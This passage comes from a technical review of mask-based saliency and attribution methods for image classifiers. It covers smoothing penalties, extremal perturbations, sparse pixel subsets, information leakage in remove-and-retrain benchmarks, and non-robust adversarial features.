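They then edited the photograph by hand, blurring one box over the jar and another over the spoon. Blurring the spoon reduced the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did. They also looked through some ImageNet pictures with that label and found what appeared to be more spoons than jars. A network trained on those pictures could well have learned that spoons go with chocolate sauce.

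The manual edit is the most convincing part of this case. A plain box has none of the intricate structure that confuses a network, so its effect is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the mask. The dataset check is weaker because it includes no count and no comparison with other labels. A spoon is a useful clue to chocolate sauce only if it is less common in pictures of soup, coffee and everything else.

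The same kind of edit can also reveal a misleading map. For a photograph of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the mask lowered it sharply. Fong and Vedaldi also simplified the masks for 5,000 photographs by blurring them further and cutting them into hard-edged shapes. The scores still fell quickly when the simplified masks were used to delete pixels with blur, noise or a constant colour. Most of these masks evidently worked because of their position rather than some delicate pattern.

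### Interchangeable pieces of evidence

Saturation makes a mask search return fragments even without any artefact. A picture might contain ten pieces of evidence for "dog": nine cells in a 3 × 3 block on the dog's face and one cell with the breeder's logo in the corner. Each adds 0.25 to the score, which is capped at 1. The network uses all ten in the same way, but any four are enough to reach the cap.

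With a size penalty of 0.01 per cell, a preservation mask that keeps all ten pieces has a total of $0.10 - 1 = -0.90$. Keeping only four gives $0.04 - 1 = -0.96$, which is better, so the search discards the other six. There are 210 ways to choose four pieces out of ten, most of them scattered, and all score equally well. The logo appears in 84 of them, or 40%, so whether the map shows it depends on chance details of the search.

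A total variation penalty breaks the tie by shape. The best masks are now the 2 × 2 blocks on the face, which have 8 borders, while any mask that includes the logo has at least 12. Any penalty, however small, therefore excludes the logo from every best mask, and the map looks tidy and stable.

In the deletion game on the same picture, the mask has to delete all ten pieces to bring the score down to 0, which incurs penalties of 0.10 for size and 0.16 for borders. Leaving the logo in place would reduce the combined penalty by only 0.05 and leave a score of 0.25. A deletion mask would therefore mark the logo that the preservation mask omits, which is a good reason to run both games.

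In practice, the difference between the two games can be reversed. Wagner and colleagues found that deletion masks were generally the sparser of the two. This may be partly because their deletion search stops once another class scores higher than the original one, when much of the evidence may still be present. A sparse deletion mask therefore doesn't prove that the network had little other evidence to use.

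Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, give direct evidence that real networks can recognise the same photograph from different parts of it. They trained a small network to draw a mask for each photograph, then trained another with a penalty for overlapping the first mask. This produced several separate masks for the same photograph, some covering the object and others covering areas or textures that usually accompany it. Even without the overlap penalty, starting from different random weights sometimes produced masks that shared no pixels. If a preservation mask covers only the dog, the network may still be able to recognise the picture from the grass or the logo alone.

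Averaging over many random masks avoids having to choose a single mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes one such method, RISE, which scores each pixel by the network's average output over the masks that keep it. In the three-input function, if each part is present half of the time, the interchangeable face and chest both score 1.005 and the grass scores 0.76. But the resulting maps are coarse because random masks usually consist of large patches, and the method needs many runs of the network.

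### Fixing the area and the smoothness in advance

The 2017 objective adds together a probability, an area and a measure of raggedness. Fong and colleagues object that these quantities are not commensurate, so different weights give different masks and nobody can say which is right. Their 2019 method removes two of the three terms. It fixes the mask's area as a fraction $a$ of the image, allows only masks from a smooth family $\mathcal{M}$, and maximises the score alone:

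$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} \; f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, and $f_c$ is now the class score before the softmax. They repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and report the smallest area at which the masked photograph scores at least as high as the whole photograph. They call the result an extremal perturbation.

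To enforce the area, the method sorts all the mask values and penalises any departure from a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. To enforce smoothness, it starts with an auxiliary mask $\bar m$ and spreads every value over its neighbourhood:

$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u - v)\,\bar m(v)$$

The kernel $k$ is a disc that is flat in the middle and fades towards the edge. Taking the maximum turns a single bright point into a disc and keeps it at full strength, whereas ordinary blurring would average it away.

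Scattered masks are still possible, but each speck takes up a whole disc of the fixed area. If a disc covers 1% of the image, a 5% mask, the smallest on the list, has room for at most five specks. That mask covers about 2,500 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. A 20 × 20 logo has only 400 pixels, so the mask would also have to show at least five times as many pixels of something else. A viewer could easily take the dog's face for the main evidence when it is only there to fill the required area.

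The raw score for "dog" can keep growing after the probability has levelled off near 1, so a search that maximises the raw score can keep more of the evidence. This does not help if the plateau is inside the network, because the raw score then levels off too.

Fong and colleagues found that a mask keeping only about 15% of one porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole photograph, presumably because the rest of the image lowered the porcupine score. When they hid the best 20% instead, the score fell to about that of a completely blurred picture. For that photograph, the same small part of the image was both sufficient and necessary for a high score, and the two results together are much more informative than either alone.

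They also tested whether the score rises steadily as the mask grows towards the final area, and found that it did in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the test compares only areas smaller than the final one. An image whose final area is 5% or 10% has no pair of smaller areas to compare, so it passes automatically.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the fixed area as a way to avoid sensitivity to $\lambda$ and to get more interpretable masks. The first advantage is real, since readers can interpret a mask "of 10% of the image" but not "a mask with $\lambda = 0.0001$". But the choice of kernel still affects what the map can show, and users may not think to vary it because it no longer appears as a term.

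### Suppressing artefacts without smoothing

Wagner and colleagues removed the artefacts inside the network instead. Each unit of a network responds to some feature at some place in the picture. Their rule is that the masked picture may activate a unit only as far as the original photograph did:

$$0 \le h_i(\text{masked picture}) \le h_i(\text{photograph})$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, and the inequality is reversed for negative outputs. When a step of the search would push a unit past its limit, the method blocks the part of the gradient that flows through that unit, so it can keep or delete features in the photograph but can hardly create new ones. The search can still adjust each pixel of the mask separately, so the mask can be as detailed as the photograph.

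In a repeat of the test with the least likely class, the defence cut the search's success rate from 100% of the photographs to 0.2% on one network and to zero on the other three. This is strong evidence that artefacts can be prevented without enforcing smoothness.

Fine masks also revealed biases that involve more than one object. For photographs of hockey pucks and ping-pong balls, the search had to delete parts of the players and their equipment before GoogLeNet changed its answer. For school buses, the preserved pixels kept their yellow colour, while for minivans they mostly followed edges. When Wagner and colleagues then swapped the photographs' colour channels, only 8.3% of the correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The samples were small, with 42 buses and 21 minivans, but the gap is large. The players are a clearer example of a shortcut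 than the yellow, which is arguably part of what makes a bus a school bus.

Eye photographs give a more direct measure of what coarse maps lose. Wagner and colleagues tested their method on 89 retina images in which experts had marked signs of diabetic eye disease, and compared it with an earlier approach that used class activation maps. Both methods had to cover at least half of the marked region.

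| Type of lesion | Class activation maps | Fine-grained masks |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| Hard exudates | 93.3% | 81.6% |
| Soft exudates | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Small red dots | 50% | 86.0% |

The coarse maps did better on the first three types, and the fine masks did far better on the small dots, which cover only a few pixels. The classifiers may also have differed, so the method may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern agrees with the earlier result that SmoothGrad made integrated gradients worse on retina images.

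The filter does not make every fragment trustworthy. For ResNet-50, the fine masks contain a grid-like pattern that continues faintly outside the object. Researchers had earlier seen similar grids in gradient maps and suspected that the network's skip connections, which carry signals past some layers, caused them. The grid might reflect how ResNet-50 processes images, but it clearly isn't a property of the things in the photograph.

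In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) point out that a smooth mask cannot separate a fine detail from an irrelevant pattern beside it, because it has to keep or delete both. They instead break the photograph into shearlets, short wave patterns of different sizes and directions, and search for the smallest set that preserves the classifier's answer. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, their method kept the harp's strings and frame and dropped the child, while smooth masks kept parts of both.

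They also measured artefacts directly, by counting the edges in the masked picture that are absent from the photograph and dividing by the number of edges in the photograph. On 500 ImageNet images, pixel masks without any smoothing scored extremely high, and one of them added a nonexistent barn to a photograph of a real barn. Smooth masks scored almost zero. Shearlet masks scored slightly higher than smooth ones but preserved more of the class probability for the amount of image they kept. This supports the view that unrestricted masks create evidence that isn't in the photograph. But counting new edges would not detect a misleading shape that a search made by leaving out real edges.

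### Whether smoothing has a justification beyond looks

The usual argument for these remedies is that they prevent artefacts. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, found that argument unsatisfactory, because it had rested on masks that look natural to people. A pattern that looks like an artefact to us may be relevant to the network. (People's liking for smooth maps is a separate problem, and a later section covers it.)

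They went on to look for a justification that does not depend on human eyes, and they found one. Their idea is that a good method should be able to support the labels that the network believes and no others. They reveal a picture's pixels on a grey background in the order that the mask ranks them, and average the label's probability along the way. If this average is $g$ and the network gives the label a probability of $f$ for the full picture, then the mask is complete to the degree $\alpha$ and sound to the degree $\beta$ when

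$$\alpha f \;\le\; g \;\le\; \frac{f}{\beta}$$

In one photograph the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A mask with weak smoothing raised "desktop computer" to 0.29 on average, more than twice what the network believed. Stronger smoothing gave 0.15. The same thing happened over 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, where they took the worst result over all labels for each picture and then averaged:

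| Version of their mask method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid and strong total variation penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Full-resolution grid | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Penalty ten times weaker | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Smoothing a mask reduces completeness very little and improves soundness a lot. For example, suppose six neighbouring inputs contribute 2, −1, 2, −1, 2 and −1 to a dog score, and a positive total means "dog". The full total is 3. A scattered mask can keep just the three negative inputs and seem to prove that the picture shows no dog. If the mask must consist of two neighbouring inputs, every choice adds up to 1, so no allowed mask can support the wrong answer.

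Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this for classifiers that are weighted sums. In their theorem, the inputs are first shuffled at random, which destroys any real connection between neighbours. So smoothness helps there by leaving the search fewer masks to choose from, not because true evidence tends to be compact. Almost any restriction unrelated to the labels might do the same.

That is a good reason to smooth, but smoothing doesn't prevent omissions. In the ten-piece example, the smooth mask on the dog's face is complete and doesn't support a false label, yet it leaves out the logo. Smoothing doesn't fully prevent false evidence either. For one picture of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, but a mask with the total variation penalty still raised it to 0.71.

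Changing the classifier can also make masks smoother. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a second network to produce masks. They kept the classifier fixed in one version and let it keep learning from masked pictures in another, so that masks could no longer fool it with the same tricks. The second version generally gave more contiguous masks that matched the labelled objects better. Phang and colleagues caution that such masks show what any classifier might find useful and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. For example, the animal rescue charity could get an accurate outline of the dog even if its own classifier relied on the logo.

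### Masks with a guaranteed shape

Recent methods still favor smooth shapes. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses a total variation penalty to suppress "noisy, isolated activations". As a second safeguard, it fills the area outside the mask with random content and requires the network's prediction to stay the same. A pattern that works only against one background should fail this test. A small, isolated region of real evidence would probably pass, but the total variation penalty may still remove it.

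Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) go further in *Extremal Contours* by making fragments impossible. They describe ordinary masks as often fragmented and overfitted, and say that smoothing them reduces fidelity. Their mask is the inside of a single closed curve around a movable centre. A few wave coefficients set the distance from the centre to the edge in each direction, and a penalty on the faster waves keeps the outline round. The method then searches for a small region that preserves the network's internal description of the picture when the region is visible and destroys that description when the region is blurred.

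On 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, the smooth masks of 2019 scored 0.091 on a faithfulness test and the contours scored 0.050. With DINO, a network trained without labels, the contours scored 0.045 and the smooth masks −0.052. All of these correlations are close to zero, so neither method did well on this test. The contours covered the annotated object better than the smooth masks on DINO but slightly worse on ResNet-50.

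Karimzadeh and colleagues also started the search from nine places in one picture, and every contour ended up on the same object. This consistency makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't show that the object was the only evidence, because one contour cannot mark two separate places. If a classifier used both the dog's face and the breeder's logo, the contour would have to leave one out or stretch across the lawn between them. The method allows several contours, but the user must choose the number before the search begins.

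## Tests that keep, remove or retrain on the highlighted pixels

When an unrestricted search returns a few scattered pixels, they may carry real information about the class that people fail to see, or they may only confuse the network. To test this, researchers keep only those pixels, or delete them, and measure how well a classifier can still identify the object. They also use similar tests to rank attribution methods.

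### Recognising pictures from 5% of their pixels

Carter and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ship, horse and truck. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Their procedure, backward selection, starts with the whole picture and replaces one pixel at a time with the average colour. At each step it picks the pixel whose loss does the least harm to the network's confidence in its answer. The aim is a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels $S$ that keeps the confidence in class $c$ above a threshold $\tau$ on its own:

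$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

With a threshold of 0.99, the subsets for the network ResNet18 averaged 2.5% of the picture, or about 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

For their main test, they kept 5% of the pixels in each picture, about 51. A ResNet18 trained on whole photographs classified 94.8% of these reduced pictures correctly and was slightly more confident about them than about the originals. This result alone proves little, because the procedure had selected pixels that kept that network's confidence high. So they trained new networks from scratch on reduced pictures and tested them on reduced pictures not used in training.

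| Pixels kept in training and test pictures | Accuracy of ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| All | 95.2% |
| 5%, chosen by backward selection | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 51.3% |

Four people then tried to classify 100 pictures that the networks had recognised with at least 99% confidence. They got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Random guessing would get 10% right. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in patterns that mean nothing to people.

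The comparison with people is a little unfair because the new networks had trained on tens of thousands of labelled dotted pictures, while the four people had seen none. The people's scores show that the fragments are meaningless at first sight, but someone with enough practice might learn to read them.

### Whether the fragments only reflect overconfidence

Neural networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies. If a network reaches 99% confidence too easily, a few pixels may be enough. The small subsets of pixels would then reveal a fault in the network's confidence rather than a pattern in the photographs.

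Carter and colleagues tested this by recalibrating the networks. They divided the raw class scores by a constant chosen to bring confidence closer to accuracy on separate pictures. For ResNet18, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and the subsets grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture. For another network, VGG16, the subsets grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but this is weak evidence because only 23 of the 10,000 test pictures still reached 99% confidence.

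Retraining answers the objection more directly. A new network starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit the old one's overconfidence. It can reach 95% accuracy on new dotted pictures only if something in the dots correlates with the class, though what that is remains to be settled.

The ImageNet results are similar but less striking. Backward selection would need about 4 billion runs of the network for one ImageNet photograph, so Carter and colleagues used a faster version that relies on gradients and removes 100 pixels at a time. The classifier Inception v3 needed only 9% of a photograph's pixels, on average, to reach 90% confidence. Many of those pixels were near the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky. New networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for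 the original network on whole photographs.

I'd be cautious about the borders, though.

On CIFAR-10, the fast version also tended to select pixels near the image edges, while the slow version mostly did not. For one network, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom border because of the rule for breaking ties between equally dispensable pixels, and the pattern faded when ties were broken at random. Where the selected pixels fall therefore depends partly on the search. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every subset is still sufficient for the network's answer, but a saturated score can have many sufficient subsets, and the search returns only one.

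Networks trained on a random 10% of ImageNet pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, so careful selection added only 7 points. A random 10% of a photograph 299 pixels wide is about 8,900 pixels, as many as in a thumbnail 94 pixels wide, and people recognise most objects in thumbnails of that size. Much of the information in sparse pixels may therefore be the ordinary kind that people use to recognise objects, but spread too thinly for them to see.

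### What the shape of a mask gives away

The selected dots are far less useful to a network that has not trained on dotted pictures. Carter and colleagues gave the dots selected using one ResNet18 to a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights, and it classified 25.8% of the pictures correctly. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Random dots gave about 10%, so other networks do respond to something in the selected dots, but only weakly. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different predictive patterns and that each network learns its own. Accuracy may also have dropped partly because the dotted pictures were unlike those the networks had trained on.

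Another explanation is that the positions of the pixels may reveal the class, because the network that chose them had access to the whole photograph. Suppose it recognises ships by their hulls but happens to keep pixels along the top edge of every ship picture and along the bottom edge of every truck picture. A new network could then name the class from the positions alone, even if every pixel were grey. Its answer would depend on the first network's classification rather than on evidence in the pixels themselves.

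Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They analyse it with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an altered picture $x'$, a class $C$ and a mask $M$,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

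The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which is what a test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third subtracts the part of that information that the altered picture does not reveal.

Their example has two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map marks the object, and the test paints the marked pixels grey, but the grey hole still shows where the object was. Once we know the mask, the remaining pixels add no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask identifies the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The hole is visible in the altered picture, so the third term is 0. The altered picture therefore still contains the full bit, and a retrained network can classify every picture correctly.

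Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, with no pixel values from the photographs. The masks came from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (another gradient method), and averaged versions of both. With the most informative masks, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for whole photographs. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already warned that a retrained network could use the positions of missing pixels as cues.

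Carter and colleagues also trained networks on pixel subsets selected using a different architecture. They take the high accuracy as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals rather than features specific to one model.

| Network that chose the pixels | Network trained on them | Accuracy on the 5% subsets | Trained network's usual accuracy on whole pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
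| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

These results do not rule out leakage. Any architecture can learn to read a mask's shape, so leakage would also produce success across architectures. The accuracies also vary with the network that chose the pixels. ResNet20 did better with 5% of the pixels than it normally does with all of them, which is hard to explain unless the selection passed on some of ResNet18's ability. Real evidence in the pixels could produce the same pattern, because the procedure keeps pixels that support the first network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Training a network on only the positions of the kept pixels would help to separate the two explanations, but Carter and colleagues do not report such a test.

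The choice of pixels in a random subset cannot reveal the class, because it doesn't depend on the image. The 51.3% accuracy of random subsets on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that sparse pixels carry information about the class. It is still unclear how much of the remaining 44 points comes from the pixels themselves and how much from the way they were chosen.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

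A cleaner test would leave the test pictures untouched. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran such a test without masks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They used adversarial perturbations, which are changes too faint for people to notice that make a network give a wrong answer.

They imperceptibly altered a picture of, say, a dog until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label. They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to any person. They then trained a new network on the altered set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

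| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog picture carried the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would misclassify ordinary dogs. The new network still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned from the faint perturbations. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures, because they helped the network classify untouched photographs.

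Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. If $y$ is the label, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, a feature $f$ is useful when $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst small change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. The consequence for saliency maps is uncomfortable. Ilyas and colleagues argue that while models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. (Carter and colleagues likewise warn against methods that steer maps towards human expectations.)

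The experiment doesn't show that Carter's dots are these features. A perturbation changes a whole picture slightly, whereas a subset keeps a few pixels unchanged. Carter and colleagues also found apparently meaningless subsets in a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. But Ilyas and colleagues do establish that we can't dismiss a fragment as noise just because it looks like noise.

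Later work has narrowed this finding but not overturned it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people would recognise, while others are independent artefacts of the dataset. A speck that looks meaningless in isolation could therefore be part of a dog's ear.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the features help with other kinds of training. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. Across all four training methods on CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts of one kind of training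 than to useful features. This hardly reduces their importance to someone investigating a supervised classifier, because a saliency map should reveal the shortcuts that the classifier learned.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish perturbations that exploit predictive patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which use no features of the data and exploit quirks of one trained network. They made some perturbations in the usual way and designed others not to fool separately trained copies of the network. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, the usual perturbations still produced the wrong label 95% of the time. The others did so 4% of the time, and 86% of the pictures containing them went back to their correct label.

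Researchers could run the same two checks on a suspicious fragment, testing it on other copies of the network and shifting the picture slightly. Carter's subsets do rather poorly on the first check, at 25.8%. But a network can learn a real shortcut that its copies miss, so a fragment that works on only one network isn't necessarily a quirk of that network.

### Holes in the picture

Tests that delete pixels without retraining the network have a problem, because the deletion creates a picture unlike any the network has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%, so most of the information was still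 there but the original network couldn't use it.

Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe how the holes left by masking can mislead a network. When scattered square patches of an image are greyed out, a ResNet often predicts "maze" or "crossword". Even a single hole can mislead through its shape, so a network may still predict "sunglasses" after the sunglasses are masked out if the hole has their outline. Similarly, blacking out a prairie grouse often produces the prediction "black grouse".

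Balasubramanian and Feizi's alternative, layer masking, runs the network only on the visible part of the picture. At every layer it discards the hidden region and pads the edge of the visible region with averages of neighbouring values, so that the network does not detect a sharp border. The choice of masking method can reverse a test's result. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed square patches either at random or in order of importance as ranked by published saliency maps, and averaged the network's accuracy over all stages of removal.

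| How they removed the patches | Random order | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Painted black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Painted grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

A lower score is supposed to mean that the test removed more important evidence. With grey or black paint, removing patches in random order looks better than following the saliency maps, because scattered patches resemble a crossword more than one large hole does. With layer masking, the saliency maps do better than the random order, as expected.

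Another remedy is to have a generative model fill the hole with plausible content, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that the model may restore what the test was meant to remove. If someone deletes a dog's snout, the most likely filling is another snout. The test then measures whether the rest of the picture implies a snout, rather than whether the classifier needs one. In the animal rescue charity's case, a model that fills the corner with grass would give a fair test of whether the classifier relies on the breeder's logo, but a model trained on the breeder's photographs might paint the logo back in.

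### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues use retraining to benchmark attribution methods, in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each method, they take every training and test picture and replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its pixels with the average colour. They then train five new networks and record their accuracy. The method whose deletions lower accuracy the most gets the best score.

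They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones on top. When they removed the top-ranked inputs without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs, or 75% of the total, were gone.

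On real photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Squaring those maps before averaging them did far better, as did VarGrad, which measures how much they vary.

Most people want to know whether a map is faithful to the network that produced it, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network trained on the altered images. Suppose the charity's classifier relies on the breeder's logo, and a faithful map marks it. ROAR deletes the logo, the new network learns to recognise dogs by their faces, and accuracy barely falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend looking for sudden falls at higher levels of deletion.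 Looking for these falls helps to find out what the dataset contains, but not which of two redundant cues the original classifier used.

Leakage also distorts the scores. In ROAR, a mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high, which makes a good map look bad. Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the deleted pixels harder to spot. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four neighbours that share a side get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four at the corners get 1/12 each. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together.

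A consistent benchmark should rank methods similarly whether it deletes the most important pixels first or the least important first. When deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings of eight methods was −0.01, meaning no agreement. Filling them from neighbouring pixels raised it to 0.61. For example, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came last among four related methods in one order and first in the other with the fixed colour, but first in both with the neighbour filling.

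Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining now correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped it and named the result ROAD (remove and debias), which takes about a hundredth of the computing time.

### Why blurring a map improves its score

Both benchmarks still favor smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gave an early hint of this. Grad-CAM and the smooth masks of 2019 scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed maps. After some smoothing, the detailed maps scored about as well as the other two.

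Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, made the problem precise. Let $A$ be a map, $\tilde{A}$ a blurred copy, $X$ the photograph and $Z$ the facts about the model and the attribution method that the map might reveal. Then

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Blurring a saliency map uses only the map itself, so the blurred copy can't contain any information about the model that the original lacks. If the copy scores better, the improvement must have another cause.

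They use a two-pixel image to prove that a map can lose all its information and still score better. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label is the value of the first pixel. Half the time the model under study relies on the first pixel, and the map is (2, 1). Half the time it relies on the second, and the map is (1, 2). Both maps are perfectly faithful. Replacing both scores with fixed values derived from their sum, such as (3, 2.9), makes the map the same every time, so it reveals nothing about the model.

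ROAR at 50% sets the higher-scoring pixel to 0. The new map always deletes the first pixel, after which a retrained classifier is 50% accurate, no better than chance. The faithful maps delete the first pixel only half of the time, and the best retrained classifier is 75% accurate. Because lower accuracy counts as better, ROAR ranks the new map above the faithful ones, even though it reveals nothing. ROAR favors maps that delete whatever predicts the label, whether or not the model uses it.

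This example proves that the failure is possible, but its rule is contrived and isn't a blur. So Song and colleagues tested real blurring on three collections of photographs, with nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. Replacing each pixel's value in the map with the highest one nearby, which also makes maps blobbier, improved the scores in 74 and 76 comparisons. Some of the differences were small, and Grad-CAM gave no clear result, probably because its maps are already coarse.

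A defender of ROAR could say that some of these improvements are deserved. Blurring adds no information, but it can make existing information easier to use, which the theorem doesn't exclude. If a noisy map gives slightly higher scores to a dog's face, averaging neighbouring scores may lift the face above the noise and make the top 10% of pixels a better choice.

The comparison of two random baselines is harder to dismiss. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither baseline uses any information about a model.

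| Share of the picture deleted | Accuracy after deleting random pixels | Accuracy after deleting a random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A block covering 30% of the picture did far more damage than scattered pixels covering 90%, probably because neighbouring pixels are very similar. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side. A network can infer an isolated missing pixel from those around it, but not the middle of a large hole. This also suggests why ROAD doesn't solve the problem, since filling from the neighbours works best for scattered pixels.

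Smoothness also predicts how different methods score. Across the unblurred maps, the total variation of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of deletion. That correlation alone would not prove a bias, because better methods might produce smoother maps. Together with the results for random blocks, though, it makes a ROAR ranking very weak evidence that a smooth map is more faithful than a fragmented one. Song and colleagues still see a use for the benchmark, but they recommend reporting total variation with every score.

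In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to deleting whole pixels. Suppose either of two pixels is enough to separate two classes. One map scores them 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. Accuracy falls only when both pixels are gone, so ROAR rates the maps equally, even if one has the right proportions and the other has them reversed. Their alternative subtracts the map from the picture and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the unnatural traces. It then retrains a classifier and counts how many pictures the classifier has misclassified at any stage. This avoids leaving holes in the picture, but the result depends on what the image generator treats as natural.

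ROAR's bias toward compact deletions matters most when a shortcut is scattered. If the charity's classifier depended on faint marks spread across the picture, deleting the pixels highlighted by a faithful map would leave many intact neighbours, and a new network could use them to guess the missing pixels. Deleting a smooth patch over the dog would leave none, so ROAR could well give a better score to a map that highlighted the dog.

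## Controlled experiments on whether maps follow what the model learned

A more direct test than ROAR is to train several classifiers that differ in one known respect and compare their maps of the same photographs. If the maps look alike for a classifier that relies on a logo and one that doesn't, a bright logo on a map is very weak evidence that the classifier relies on it.

### One watermark in three training sets

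Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this test with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection, two of which had a pale, translucent watermark over the upper part of some pictures. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it was unrelated to the class. The third version had no watermarks.

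They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three versions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image, so guessing gives 50%.

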